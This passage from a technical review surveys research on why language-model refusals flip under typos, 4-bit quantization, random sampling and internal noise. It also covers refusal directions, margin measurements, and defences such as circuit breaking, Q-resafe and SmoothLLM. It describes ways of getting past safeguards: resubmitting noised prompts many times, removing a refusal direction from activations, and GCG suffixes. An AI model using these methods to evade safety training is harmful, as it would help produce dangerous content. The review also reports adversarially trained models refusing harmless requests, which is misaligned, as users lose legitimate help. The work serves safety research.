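Errors by the judge can produce the same shape. Biroli labelled 500 answers from the 3B model by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts, and found that only 14% of the answers flagged by Granite Guardian were harmful, compared with 79% for HarmBench. On the 20 hardest prompts, almost all of Granite Guardian's flags were wrong, and it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of answers. At that rate, a prompt the model never complies with has a 76% chance of at least one flag in 100 attempts. So the sharp drop in the 3B data probably reflects Granite Guardian's errors more than the language model's behaviour, and any forecast for thousands of attempts has the same problem unless someone has checked the judge on the hardest prompts.

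### Limits of the fitted barriers

Biroli tested five language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, including one base model without refusal training. Most runs added noise to the prompt's internal representation rather than its text. A control with character noise in the text, run on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fitted the same formulas with an average error of 1.7 points. Biroli ran this control only at temperature 1, so the formula's predicted effect of temperature is untested for typos.

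The barriers also depend on the strength of the noise. Doubling it on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct lowered the mean of the supposedly fixed barrier *a* from 5.00 to 1.66. Biroli tuned the noise separately for each language model so that typical compliance was between about 1% and 5%. For Llama 3.1 8B, raising the noise strength from just 0.013 to 0.017 increased typical compliance from zero to 18%. The contrast between Llama and Gemma may therefore partly reflect the noise strengths chosen for them.

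For the same reason, the fits can't show whether larger language models resist noise better. Biroli describes Qwen2.5 7B as safer than the 3B version. With Granite Guardian as the judge, typical compliance per attempt was 1.2% for the 7B model and 4.6% for the 3B, but the 3B model had received stronger noise. When HarmBench judged the same answers, the 7B model had the higher rate, at 0.23% compared with 0.15% for the 3B.

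## Measurements inside the model

Changed characters, rounded weights and random sampling can each turn a refusal into compliance. The simplest explanation is that, at the start of an answer, the refusing token often scores only slightly higher than the runner-up. A typo or a rounded weight can change the token scores and so shrink or reverse this lead, called the margin. Sampling doesn't change the scores, but it sometimes picks the runner-up.

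If this margin account is right, scores in the first tokens should predict whether the model will comply, and they do so fairly well. Adding random noise inside the network should weaken refusals, which it did clearly in one of the two models tested and less consistently in the other. Quantized models that lose refusals should also differ internally from those that keep them, but the one study that looked for such a difference found nothing useful.

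### The first few tokens

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, measured the margin token by token. They drew up one list of words typical of compliance and another of words typical of refusal. At each step *t*, they averaged the ten highest scores in each list and took the difference:

$$S_t = \mu_{\text{comply}}(t) - \mu_{\text{refuse}}(t)$$

A positive value indicates a tendency towards compliance. The team tested three kinds of jailbreak on four open models, using greedy decoding and 60 harmful prompts for each combination of jailbreak and model, which produced 720 answers.

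A randomly chosen successful jailbreak had a higher average margin over its first five tokens than a randomly chosen failed one 77% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The opening is therefore a good but imperfect predictor of the outcome. In 40% of the failed jailbreaks, the scores favoured compliance before the first token but refusal on average over the whole answer. The scores are averages over word lists, not probabilities, so a slightly positive margin doesn't necessarily mean that the model was about to comply. Still, the balance between compliance and refusal can evidently shift after the opening.

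Biroli's barrier model is consistent with this, since part of its resistance doesn't depend on temperature. If a refusal depended only on one token's lead over the others, temperature would affect all of the resistance.

The refusal signal can also weaken at the start of an answer when the request is harmless. *First Token Matters* (2026) tracked such a signal in two reasoning models. On harmless requests, it dropped noticeably around the first generated token in R1-8B but stayed comparatively stable in R1-7B.

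All of this evidence is correlational, and none of it comes from comparing models of different sizes trained the same way. The margin measurements come from jailbreaks, so measuring the margin on clean and mistyped copies of the same prompts would test much more directly whether the account holds for random noise.

### What one changed character does to the tokens

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually gives a common word its own token, including the space before it. A misspelled word often has no token of its own, so the tokenizer splits it into smaller pieces. The table shows how a typical tokenizer might split a harmless sentence, with ␣ marking a space. The exact pieces depend on the model's vocabulary.

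| Change | Text | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | The garden needs water | The · ␣garden · ␣needs · ␣water |
| One letter replaced | The gaxden needs water | The · ␣ga · x · den · ␣needs · ␣water |
| One space deleted | The gardenneeds water | The · ␣garden · needs · ␣water |
| Block added at the end | The garden needs water q#7 | The · ␣garden · ␣needs · ␣water · ␣q · # · 7 |

The network receives a separate list of numbers for each token, not the letters themselves. One wrong letter in "garden" therefore replaces that word's list with three others, and the network has to infer the word from them. Models can often do this because their training text contains many misspellings.

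Vega and colleagues suggest that scattered changes did more damage than inserted blocks because they are more likely to produce a token sequence that keeps the meaning of the request but looks unlike anything in the safety training data. The model would then understand the request without having been trained to refuse it in that form. They did not test this explanation.

A simpler explanation that fits the same results is that scattered changes can damage the word that marks a request as harmful, so the model may fail to recognise the harm. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could compare typos that split a word into many tokens with typos that make it equally hard for a person to read but barely change its tokens.

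Models without explicit safety training provide an indirect test of whether unfamiliar tokens work by evading safety training. If so, scattered changes should have little advantage over blocks in these models. This was true in Mistral, where scattered noise added 20.4 points and blocks added about 18, but not in Vicuna, where the figures were 18.6 and about 10. Vega and colleagues themselves call Vicuna a counterexample.

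Refusals can also flip without unusual tokens. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* reworded requests in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o refused more than 94% of the reworded prompts, but about a third of the original requests got past a refusal in at least one wording. More than 20% of refusals flipped for some kinds of text, such as ransomware notes, while none flipped for executable malware. A margin that is narrow for some requests and wide for others would explain this difference, but the study measured only the models' answers.

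### Random noise in weights and activations

In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether generic noise inside the network has the same effect as the more particular disturbances caused by typos and rounding. They added normally distributed noise either to all the weights or to the activations, and compared the results with 4-bit quantization. The harmful prompts stayed the same, so this is a causal experiment.

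The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Higher perplexity means the model is worse at predicting ordinary text. The last three columns give the compliance rate as measured by two classifiers and by a search for refusal phrases.

| Disturbance | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit weights (W4A16) | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
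| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |
| Weight noise, scale 1 | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, scale 2 | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Activation noise, scale 0.08 | 12.3 | 20.3% | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| Activation noise, scale 0.10 | 15.9 | 25.7% | 37.3% | 31.5% |

Every disturbance raised compliance, as the margin account predicts, but those that did more general damage did not always raise it more. W4A16 harmed text prediction less than the weakest weight noise did, yet it raised compliance by 10.3 points by the HarmBench classifier, compared with 4.0 for that noise. Even the strongest weight noise added only 6.0 points by the same classifier. By the other two judges, the strongest noise raised compliance more than W4A16 did, but it also damaged text prediction far more. Rounding error therefore seems to harm this model's refusals more than random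 error that does similar general damage, though the experiment doesn't show why.

Qwen2 7B Instruct was less affected. W4A16 did not raise its compliance on any of the three measures, and the weakest noise raised it by at most two points. The strongest activation noise raised compliance from 29.7% to 33.9% on the HarmBench classifier, from 30.7% to 39.9% on Llama Guard 3 and from 33.3% to 42.8% on the search for refusal phrases. The strongest weight noise also raised it on the last two measures, but lowered it to 24.9% on the HarmBench classifier. Rounding both the weights and the activations to 4 bits made the model unusable, raising its perplexity from 7.6 to more than 3,000. Its measured compliance was then 0% on the HarmBench classifier, 72.3% on Llama Guard 3 and 100% on the phrase search.

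The Llama 3 result also conflicts with an earlier one from Vega and colleagues, who found that W4A16 barely changed the model's compliance on clean prompts and mainly made it more sensitive to typos. Liu and colleagues found that compliance on clean prompts doubled. The two teams used different prompts and judges, and they may have rounded the weights differently. An increase in fragility may therefore show up on one test set but not on another. Liu and colleagues tested only these two models, so their results don't show whether model size matters.

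### One refusal direction or several

As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in space. They average the points for requests that the model should refuse, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is called a refusal direction *r*. They can strengthen or remove it in a given activation *x*:

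$$x' = x + \alpha r \qquad\text{or}\qquad x' = x - (x\cdot r)\,r$$

The first formula adds the direction to the activation with strength *α*, and the second removes the activation's component along that direction. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that removing a single direction made models stop refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of questions too incomplete to answer. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Typical values in Gemma 2 9B were 0.4 to 0.6, which correspond to angles of roughly 66 to 53 degrees.

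Pushing along any of the 11 directions nevertheless had almost the same effect. At the chosen strength, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The wording of the refusals varied by direction. For example, one direction made the model stress that it isn't human, and another made it give short expressions of confusion.

Deleting directions had less uniform effects. In Gemma, no direction calculated from one kind of refusal turned more than 14.1% of the refusals into non-refusals, but a direction calculated from a mixture of all 11 kinds turned 81.1%. In Llama 3 8B, the single-kind directions turned between 14.1% and 39.1%, and the mixed one turned 69.5%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a common core, plus features specific to a topic or style.

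These experiments show that changing activations along these directions changes behaviour, but not that typos or rounding errors act along the same directions. All three models have between seven and nine billion parameters, so the effect of model size remains untested.

### What rounding does to the refusal direction

Kadadekar measured how far quantization turned the refusal direction in the AWQ and GPTQ versions from his audit, some of which had lost more than half of their refusals. In every version, the direction kept a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original, an angle of less than about 14 degrees. How far it moved didn't distinguish the versions that lost refusals from the others, so the change in direction doesn't appear to explain the loss.

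He also measured rounding error in individual neurons, the units within a layer. He called a neuron safety-associated if it was among the 5% in its layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But the ratio was about the same in the versions that kept their refusals as in those that lost them, so it can't explain the losses. The selection rule may have produced some of the extra error, because neurons whose activity differs more between prompts may also have larger values to round.

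The two remaining probes were no more useful. One measured how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy. The other measured the entropy of the first token, which is low when one token is almost certain and high when many are plausible. Entropy is the wrong measure for testing the margin account, so this probe's failure is not evidence against that account. If a model gives a refusing token 90% probability and a complying token 10%, and rounding swaps the two, the greedy answer flips but the entropy stays the same.

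Cosine similarity has a similar gap, because it measures the angle between two directions but not how strongly harmful prompts activate them. If harmful prompts averaged 10 along the refusal direction before rounding and 6 after, the signal would be 40% weaker, but the cosine similarity could still be 1. Kadadekar lists the strength of the direction among the things to measure next.

Rounding may not have caused all of the lost refusals, because the audit may also have changed the program that ran the model, which would not affect the weights. The probes are also correlational, and the sample is small. With 11 quantized versions, a correlation must reach about 0.6 to pass the usual 5% threshold, so Kadadekar could easily have missed a moderate relation. The largest models have seven billion parameters, and he does not compare the probe results by size.

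### Where refusal sits in the weights

Transplanting weights gives more direct evidence about where refusal is located in a model. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) replaced some of the weights in a model without safety training with those of a safety-trained model of the same design. It tested two such pairs, one of seven-billion-parameter models and one of eight-billion-parameter models, on prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered.

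Each layer of these networks has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately. In the larger test, on the 7B pair, transplanting all the MLP weights made the model refuse 61 of 100 harmful prompts, while transplanting all the attention weights made it refuse 8. The MLP transplant also caused more over-refusal, with 33 of 100 selected harmless prompts refused, compared with 2 for the attention transplant. This is causal evidence that MLP weights can transfer refusal from one model to another. However, MLP weights are also far more numerous, by about four to one in Llama 3.1 8B, the base of the other pair, so some of the gap may reflect how much of the network was replaced.

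Among blocks of four layers, layers 8 to 11 had the largest effect, but only slightly. In the same test, their MLP weights alone produced 13 refusals, compared with 11 for those of layers 20 to 23. In the Llama pair, no single block produced more than 2 refusals in 30. Refusal therefore seems to depend on several blocks working together, though adding blocks did not always increase refusals. In the 7B model, six of the seven blocks together produced 64 refusals, three more than all seven.

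Liu and colleagues tested which layers are most sensitive to disturbance by adding noise to one layer at a time, or quantizing it, and measuring how much worse the model fitted a set of safety examples. They selected layers 12, 24, 29 and 31 in Llama 3 8B, and 11, 12 and 19 in Qwen2 7B, as the most sensitive. Both lists include layers near the middle of the network, but the Llama list also includes layers near the end. The weights that can transfer refusal may not be the ones where rounding does the most harm.

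### A separate mechanism for harmful content

A flipped refusal leads to harmful compliance only if the model can also produce the harmful content. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that this ability depends on different weights from refusal. They used the product of each weight and its gradient to estimate how much setting that weight to zero would reduce the probability of a harmful answer. They then deleted the weights that mattered most for harmful answers, sparing those that mattered for ordinary tasks.

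Deleting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion) sharply reduced harmful content under several jailbreaks. The models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text. Deleting weights that supported refusal had the opposite effect and left the ability to write harmful content intact. These results are causal evidence that the first set of weights is necessary for harmful answers, but not that it is sufficient.

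The margin account covers only the choice between refusing and complying, so it can't predict compliance on its own. Rounding may weaken a refusal and also damage the model's ability to give a harmful answer. This could partly explain why 4-bit Qwen 2 7B complied less in the tests by Vega and colleagues, but they did not examine that model's weights.

Orgad and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters and report that the separation between harmful content and ordinary abilities grows with model size and is stronger after safety training. They did not test whether this separation makes larger models more or less robust to typos or quantization.

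### Recognising danger at different sizes

Prosvirnin and colleagues compared model sizes and precisions. At the last token of the prompt, they estimated which words each layer was making available for later use. For each of 313 harmful prompts and 320 harmless prompts that sound alarming, they counted how many of the top 100 words related to danger or refusal. The recognition score is the chance that a random harmful prompt has a higher count than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means no recognition. They calculated a second score in the same way from words related to compliance.

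Each cell in the table shows the result at 16 bits followed by the result at 4 bits.

| Model | Recognition score | Compliance-word score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.895 → 0.854 | 0.597 → 0.644 | 20.4% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.973 → 0.969 | 0.497 → 0.545 | 4.8% → 4.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.979 → 0.973 | 0.242 → 0.280 | 6.7% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 → 0.975 | 0.662 → 0.675 | 2.2% → 2.2% |

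Recognition improved between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and then levelled off, but three sizes from one family are too few to establish a trend, and their training may have differed. At 8 bits, the recognition scores of all four models stayed almost the same. At 4 bits, only the smallest model's score fell much.

In all three Qwen3 models, 4-bit rounding made compliance words relatively more common on harmful prompts, but the share of harmful answers did not rise. Under greedy decoding, this would happen if the margin favoring refusal narrowed without reversing. But polite refusals contain some of the same words, so the models may only have changed how they phrase a refusal. The measurements are correlational, and Prosvirnin and colleagues did not test the models on prompts with typos.

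Recognising danger also doesn't guarantee a refusal. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B had nearly the same recognition score at full precision, but 75.4% of Qwen's answers to harmful prompts contained refusal phrases, compared with 95.8% of Gemma's.

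## Defences, repairs and what they cost

If refusals often depend on a narrow lead in the token scores, developers can train the model to refuse more firmly, repair the damage done by rounding, or clean up the prompt before the model reads it. People who only run a model can choose its size, precision and temperature. Of the training and repair methods described here, only circuit breaking and adversarial training have results on randomly damaged prompts, both from Vega and colleagues.

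### Circuit breaking

Circuit breaking trains a model to disrupt its own activations when it begins to produce harmful content, by pushing them away from their original values while keeping those for harmless conversations in place. Vega and colleagues tested circuit-broken versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and an adversarially trained version of Zephyr 7B. As in their basic measurement, they used greedy decoding and 25 noised copies of each prompt.

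| Model | Baseline compliance | Compliance under noise | Noise effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | 30.5% | 6.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breaking | 9.4% | 14.3% | 4.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3% | 84.3% | 19.0 |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breaking | 13.5% | 28.4% | 14.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | 85.6% | 95.0% | 9.4 |
| Zephyr 7B, adversarial training | 62.0% | 76.0% | 14.0 |

Circuit breaking cut compliance under noise by 55.9 points in Mistral and 16.2 in Llama 3. Mistral had far more room to improve because it originally complied with most of the prompts. Circuit breaking cut compliance almost as much on unchanged prompts (51.8 and 14.2 points), and noise still doubled the compliance of the circuit-broken Mistral.

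Whether circuit breaking also made refusals more robust to noise depends on the measure. Noise removed 55% of Mistral's refusals before circuit breaking and 17% after. In log-odds, however, the shift caused by noise barely changed for Mistral, from 1.0 to 0.9, and grew slightly for Llama 3, from 0.35 to 0.47. The training made both models much more likely to refuse, but it didn't clearly make them less sensitive to typos. Vega and colleagues did not check how often the circuit-broken models refuse harmless requests, so their results don't show whether the training increased those refusals too.

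### Adversarial training and refusals triggered by noise

The adversarially trained Zephyr had learned to refuse harmful prompts that ended in a 20-token suffix optimised by GCG. This training also helped somewhat against random noise, but unevenly. The model still complied with 86.4% of prompts with deleted characters, compared with 96.2% for the original Zephyr.

To make the test fairer, Vega and colleagues added random suffixes of fixed lengths. A suffix of 25 characters is about 22 tokens, close to the training length. They also added the suffixes to 80 ordinary requests from MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, and had the same judge label whether the model complied. In the second and third columns, a request counts if at least one of 25 answers was flagged. The other columns are averages over single answers.

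| Suffix length | Harmful, 25 tries: original | Harmful, 25 tries: trained | Harmful, one answer: trained | Harmless, one answer: original | Harmless, one answer: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 characters | 93.8% | 70.5% | 33.0% | 90.6% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 94.2% | 56.0% | 16.3% | 89.1% | 68.7% |
| 15 | 95.1% | 41.8% | 9.2% | 88.3% | 56.4% |
| 25 | 94.2% | 25.5% | 4.6% | 84.9% | 44.7% |
| 50 | 94.9% | 19.8% | 3.2% | 84.2% | 41.2% |

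The protection extends to suffixes longer than those used in training but weakens for shorter ones. This makes it poorly suited to everyday typing errors, which change only a character or two.

The last two columns show that the training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. With a 25-character suffix, the trained model complied with 44.7% of them, against 84.9% for the original. The requests were the same at every suffix length, so the suffix itself must have triggered most of these refusals, many of which repeated word for word the refusal sentence used in training. The model seems to have learned to refuse when it sees a long stretch of gibberish, whatever the request. Lengthening the suffix from 5 to 25 characters lowered its compliance by 37 points on harmless requests and only 28 on harmful ones. Vega and colleagues suggest that the training may also need harmless prompts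 with noise added, so that gibberish stops being a reliable cue, but they did not try this.

The single-answer averages are also useful because the main experiment reports only the outcome of 25 tries. The original Zephyr complied with 85.6% of unchanged prompts. With a five-character random suffix, it complied 83.1% of the time on a single try, and at least once in 25 tries for 93.8% of prompts. One suffix therefore made compliance slightly less likely, and the apparent effect of noise came entirely from having 25 tries. The differences were larger for the trained model, which complied with 62.0% of unchanged prompts, 33.0% of the time on a single noised try, and at least once in 25 tries for 70.5% of prompts. These results cover only one kind of noise and two versions of one model, and scattered typos may have a different effect.

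### Training against disturbed weights

Liu and colleagues tried to make refusals withstand rounding and internal noise. They first trained Llama 3 8B for 100 steps on safety examples in the usual way. A short second stage then adjusted the weights *θ* by trying a small random change *v* in both directions and comparing the resulting errors *f*:

$$g = \frac{f(\theta+\beta v) - f(\theta-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v$$

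Here *β* sets the size of the change, and each step moves the weights against *g*. Because the method measures the error only at disturbed weights, it favours weights where small disturbances do little harm. The team applied it to the layers that had proved most sensitive.

| Disturbance | Before | After ordinary safety training | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
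| 4-bit weights (W4A16) | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Weight noise, scale 2 | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |

These compliance rates come from the HarmBench classifier. Ordinary safety training produced most of the improvement. The second stage added at most 2.3 points by this measure, which could be chance on a few hundred prompts, although the other two judges' results mostly moved in the same direction. It added only 13% to the training time and needed about a third of the memory. Most of the loss in quality came from the first stage, which raised perplexity from 8.3 to 9.4 and lowered average accuracy on general tasks from 67.8% to 66.5%. All the noise was inside the network, so these results don't show whether the method helps against typos.

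### Repairing a quantized model with Q-resafe

Q-resafe, the repair method that Chen and colleagues developed, starts from a model that has already lost refusals and uses the full-precision original as its teacher. Both versions answer the same prompts. The original's answer becomes the preferred one (*y<sub>w</sub>*) and the quantized model's answer the rejected one (*y<sub>l</sub>*), so nobody has to write or label examples. Training then minimises

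$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

where *π* is the probability of an answer under the model being repaired, *π*<sub>0</sub> is its probability before the repair, and *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. This is direct preference optimisation, a standard way of training on pairs of answers.

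To limit side effects, Q-resafe changes only the weights that seem to matter most for safety. It scores each weight by the size of the weight times its gradient, updates the top 60% by default, and repeats the scoring during training. It rounds the updates to the same low precision as the rest of the model. The table shows the results for a 4-bit Llama 2 7B with different shares of weights updated.

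| Weights updated | Compliance | GPU hours | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

The original model complied with 0.3% of these prompts, so the repair restored almost all the lost refusals. Updating 60% of the weights worked nearly as well as updating all of them and took a little over half the time.

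The usefulness scores are odd because the repaired model scored higher than its teacher, the full-precision original (6.65), and the score rose as more weights changed. If sparing weights protects usefulness, the score should have fallen. The training conversations probably improved the model's answers in general, which would hide any loss of usefulness from the repair. In a harder test, where the material used for quantization included ten harmful examples, the repaired 4-bit model scored 6.59 on MT-Bench and 68.5 on AlpacaEval (the share of its answers that a judge preferred to those of an older model), compared with 6.65 and 71.4 for the original. Compliance in that test was 13.5%, far below the 71% to 85% of the unrepaired models but still far above 0.3%.

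The starting point of 42.2% matches the rate for QLoRA, a method that fine-tunes the model as well as rounding it, so Q-resafe may be repairing fine-tuning damage as much as rounding damage. For AWQ, which only rounds, Chen and colleagues did no preference training and kept the critical weights at 16 bits, much as Al Hakim and colleagues did. This uses more memory, but at temperature 0.95 it reduced compliance from 37.1% to 30.6%, compared with 29.8% for the original model.

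### Building safety into the rounding

Alignment-aware quantization tries to avoid the damage in the first place. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, start from the fact that ordinary methods only try to reproduce the model's outputs as closely as possible on average, which gives no special weight to refusals. Their method leaves the weights alone and adjusts the scaling and rotation applied to them before rounding. It minimises

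$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{chat}}\,\|\,p_Q) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_Q)$$

where KL measures how far one set of token probabilities is from another. The first term pulls the quantized model (*p<sub>Q</sub>*) towards the chat model, and the second pushes it away from the base model, which never had safety training. The second term looks only at the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models differ most. Without that restriction, a strong push (*α* = 1) wrecked the model.

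With both weights and activations at 4 bits, Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.1% on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5% for the best rival method and 62.6% at full precision. The gains were only 0.8 points for Llama 2 7B and 0.3 for Qwen2 7B. Slight changes to *α* or the number of tokens often moved the Llama 3.1 score by a point or more, so I wouldn't read much into the two smaller gains. SafetyBench also consists of multiple-choice questions, and a model can pick the safe option but still comply with a harmful request. The team did measure jailbreaks on Qwen2 7B, where their method did best, but the training text was ordinary Wikipedia prose, which contained no requests for the model to refuse.

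Fine-tuning a chat model for a new task often weakens its refusals. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the quantization step to restore them. It first fits a linear classifier to each layer of the original model to separate the activations for harmful prompts from those for harmless ones. When quantizing the fine-tuned model, it chooses the scaling and clipping so that harmless prompts keep their activations while harmful prompts move further to the harmful side of the classifier's boundary, where the original model would have refused.

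| Method | Safety before and after | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Q-resafe | Compliance 42.2% → 1.8% (Llama 2 7B, 4-bit) | 1.2 GPU hours |
| Alignment-aware quantization | SafetyBench accuracy 57.5% → 60.1% (Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit) | Perplexity 8.29 → 8.41; about 4 extra minutes on a 7B model |
| Q-realign | Harmful answers 40.4% → 7.9% (fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, 8-bit) | Task accuracy 48.0% → 47.2%; 1.4 GPU hours |

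The rows aren't a ranking, because the damage and the tests differ. In the Q-realign row, the damage came from fine-tuning data in which 5% of the examples were harmful. Tan and colleagues got similar results with Gemma 2 9B (67.1% to 4.0%) and Qwen2.5 7B (60.4% to 5.8%), while accuracy fell by 1.5 to 2.3 points. They compare the 8-bit result with an unquantized model and don't report plain 8-bit rounding as a control. Rounding alone is unlikely to explain drops this large, though, because it hardly changed compliance in the tests by Vega and colleagues.

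The usefulness tests for all three methods use ordinary questions and tasks, but over-refusal usually appears on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Pushing "harmful" activations away from a boundary could easily move the activations for some of these requests too.

All three teams measured success on prompts without random noise, which is a bigger gap for the question of typos. A repair that works on clean prompts could still leave damage that shows mainly under noise, like the damage Vega and colleagues found in 4-bit Llama 3.

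### Adding noise as a defence

Random noise can also protect a model. *SmoothLLM* (2023) found that inserting random characters amounting to 10% of an optimised GCG suffix, or overwriting a stretch of that length, cut the attack's success rate to below 1%. The defence makes several copies of each incoming prompt, changes random characters in each, collects the model's answers and decides by majority vote. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as a wrapper that works around any language model, so the model needs no retraining.

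Random noise can disrupt an optimised suffix and also weaken refusals of plain requests. The suffix works because a search tuned its exact characters, and a random change is far more likely to spoil that tuning than to improve it. A plain request that the model refuses has no such tuning, so noise can make refusal more or less likely, and occasionally the change is large enough for the model to comply.

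What differs most is how the answers are counted. Vega and colleagues count a prompt as a failure if one, two or three answers in 25 comply, whereas SmoothLLM follows the majority. If each noised copy independently has the same chance of drawing a compliant answer, the two ways of counting give very different results:

| Chance of compliance per copy | At least one of 25 complies | Most of 25 comply |
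|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | Less than 0.0001% |
| 40% | Almost 100% | 15% |
| 60% | Almost 100% | 85% |

A majority vote should therefore suppress the rare compliant answers that a persistent user hopes for. It also strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, so it would not help with a model like Zephyr, which complies with most harmful prompts. Both conclusions rest on arithmetic, because Vega and colleagues did not test SmoothLLM against their own noise.

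This defence has to compute many answers for every request, and ordinary users get an answer to a damaged version of what they wrote. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that character changes can distort normal questions so much that the model can't interpret them, and that they give only moderate protection against attacks like PAIR, which rewrite the request in fluent language. It proposes changes that keep the meaning instead, such as paraphrases and summaries.

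RandomEC, a related defence, deletes random parts of the prompt and blocks the request if a judge finds any of the resulting versions unsafe. This is cautious, but each extra version checked is another chance for a false alarm, so more harmless requests get blocked. JailGuard, also related, compares the answers to several noised copies of the prompt and treats large variation between them as a warning sign. In principle this suits the problem well, since a refusal that flips under small changes would produce this variation.

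### Correcting typos and rewording prompts

Vega and colleagues suggest four lightweight defences against random noise: correcting typos, paraphrasing the prompt, splitting it into different tokens, and rejecting text to which a language model assigns very low probability. They did not test these defences, but their other results give some idea of what to expect.

A perfect typo corrector would turn all 25 noised copies back into the same prompt. Under greedy decoding, they would then all get the same answer, and Llama 3's compliance on prompts with deleted characters would drop from 40.0% to its baseline of 23.6%. At temperature 1, it would drop only from 48.9% to 44.9%, because the user would still get 25 randomly sampled answers. A real corrector would also make mistakes, particularly with names, code and unusual words.

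Paraphrasing removes typos too, but if it is random, each attempt produces a new version of the request, and *Prompt Injection Evaluations* found that a change of wording can be enough to flip a refusal. Splitting words into unusual tokens could also backfire. Vega and colleagues suspect that typos work by producing tokens unlike those in the safety training data, and if so, this defence would produce such tokens as well. Rejecting improbable text should work best against blocks of gibberish, which are the least effective kind of noise, and it would presumably annoy people who type badly.

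### Choosing size, precision and temperature

Vega and colleagues rank defensive training as the strongest influence on safety under noise, followed by model size, quantization and sampling. The ranking rests on one striking example for each factor, so it may not hold for a given model. For Llama 3, circuit breaking lowered compliance under noise by 16.2 points, and avoiding 4-bit weights lowered it by 10.5.

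Vicuna, one of four families in their experiment with results for more than one size and for three precisions, illustrates the trade against memory.

| Version | Memory for weights | Baseline compliance | Compliance under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 4-bit weights | 3.5 GB | 41.1% | 63.0% |
| 7B, 8-bit | 7 GB | 37.3% | 53.6% |
| 7B, 16-bit | 14 GB | 41.3% | 55.6% |
| 13B, 16-bit | 26 GB | 32.0% | 46.2% |

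Reducing precision from 16 to 8 bits halves the memory with no visible loss of safety, and usually speeds the model up. Reducing it further to 4 bits saves another 3.5 GB but adds 9.4 points of compliance under noise. The 13B model is safer, but it needs nearly twice the memory and roughly twice the computation per token. At 8 bits it would fit into 13 GB, slightly less than the 7B model needs at 16. That would be the best use of the memory if the 13B model tolerated 8-bit rounding as well as the 7B model did, but the experiment did not test this. Choosing a larger model for safety may not work, since Phi 3 Medium complied more than the smaller Phi 3 models.

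Lowering the temperature doesn't use more memory or slow the model down, but it makes answers less varied, which matters more for fiction or brainstorming than for factual questions. It has little effect on the safety of a single answer, but it helps against a user who keeps trying.

Vega and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson for commercial services. They suggest that allowing greedy decoding may raise the risk, because noise increased compliance most in that setting. Their argument is based on the increase caused by noise, not on total compliance, which was about the same or lower with greedy decoding. A service that fixes the temperature at 1, as a forum user reported for GPT-5, rules out greedy decoding, but it also samples a new response each time a prompt is resubmitted.

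Users of an open model can often change the temperature as well, so the setting protects only against those who don't control it. A hosted service can also limit how often someone sends nearly the same request. A cap of a few dozen would have cut short most of the long searches that Hughes and colleagues ran, but it would also stop some people rephrasing an innocent question that the model kept misunderstanding.
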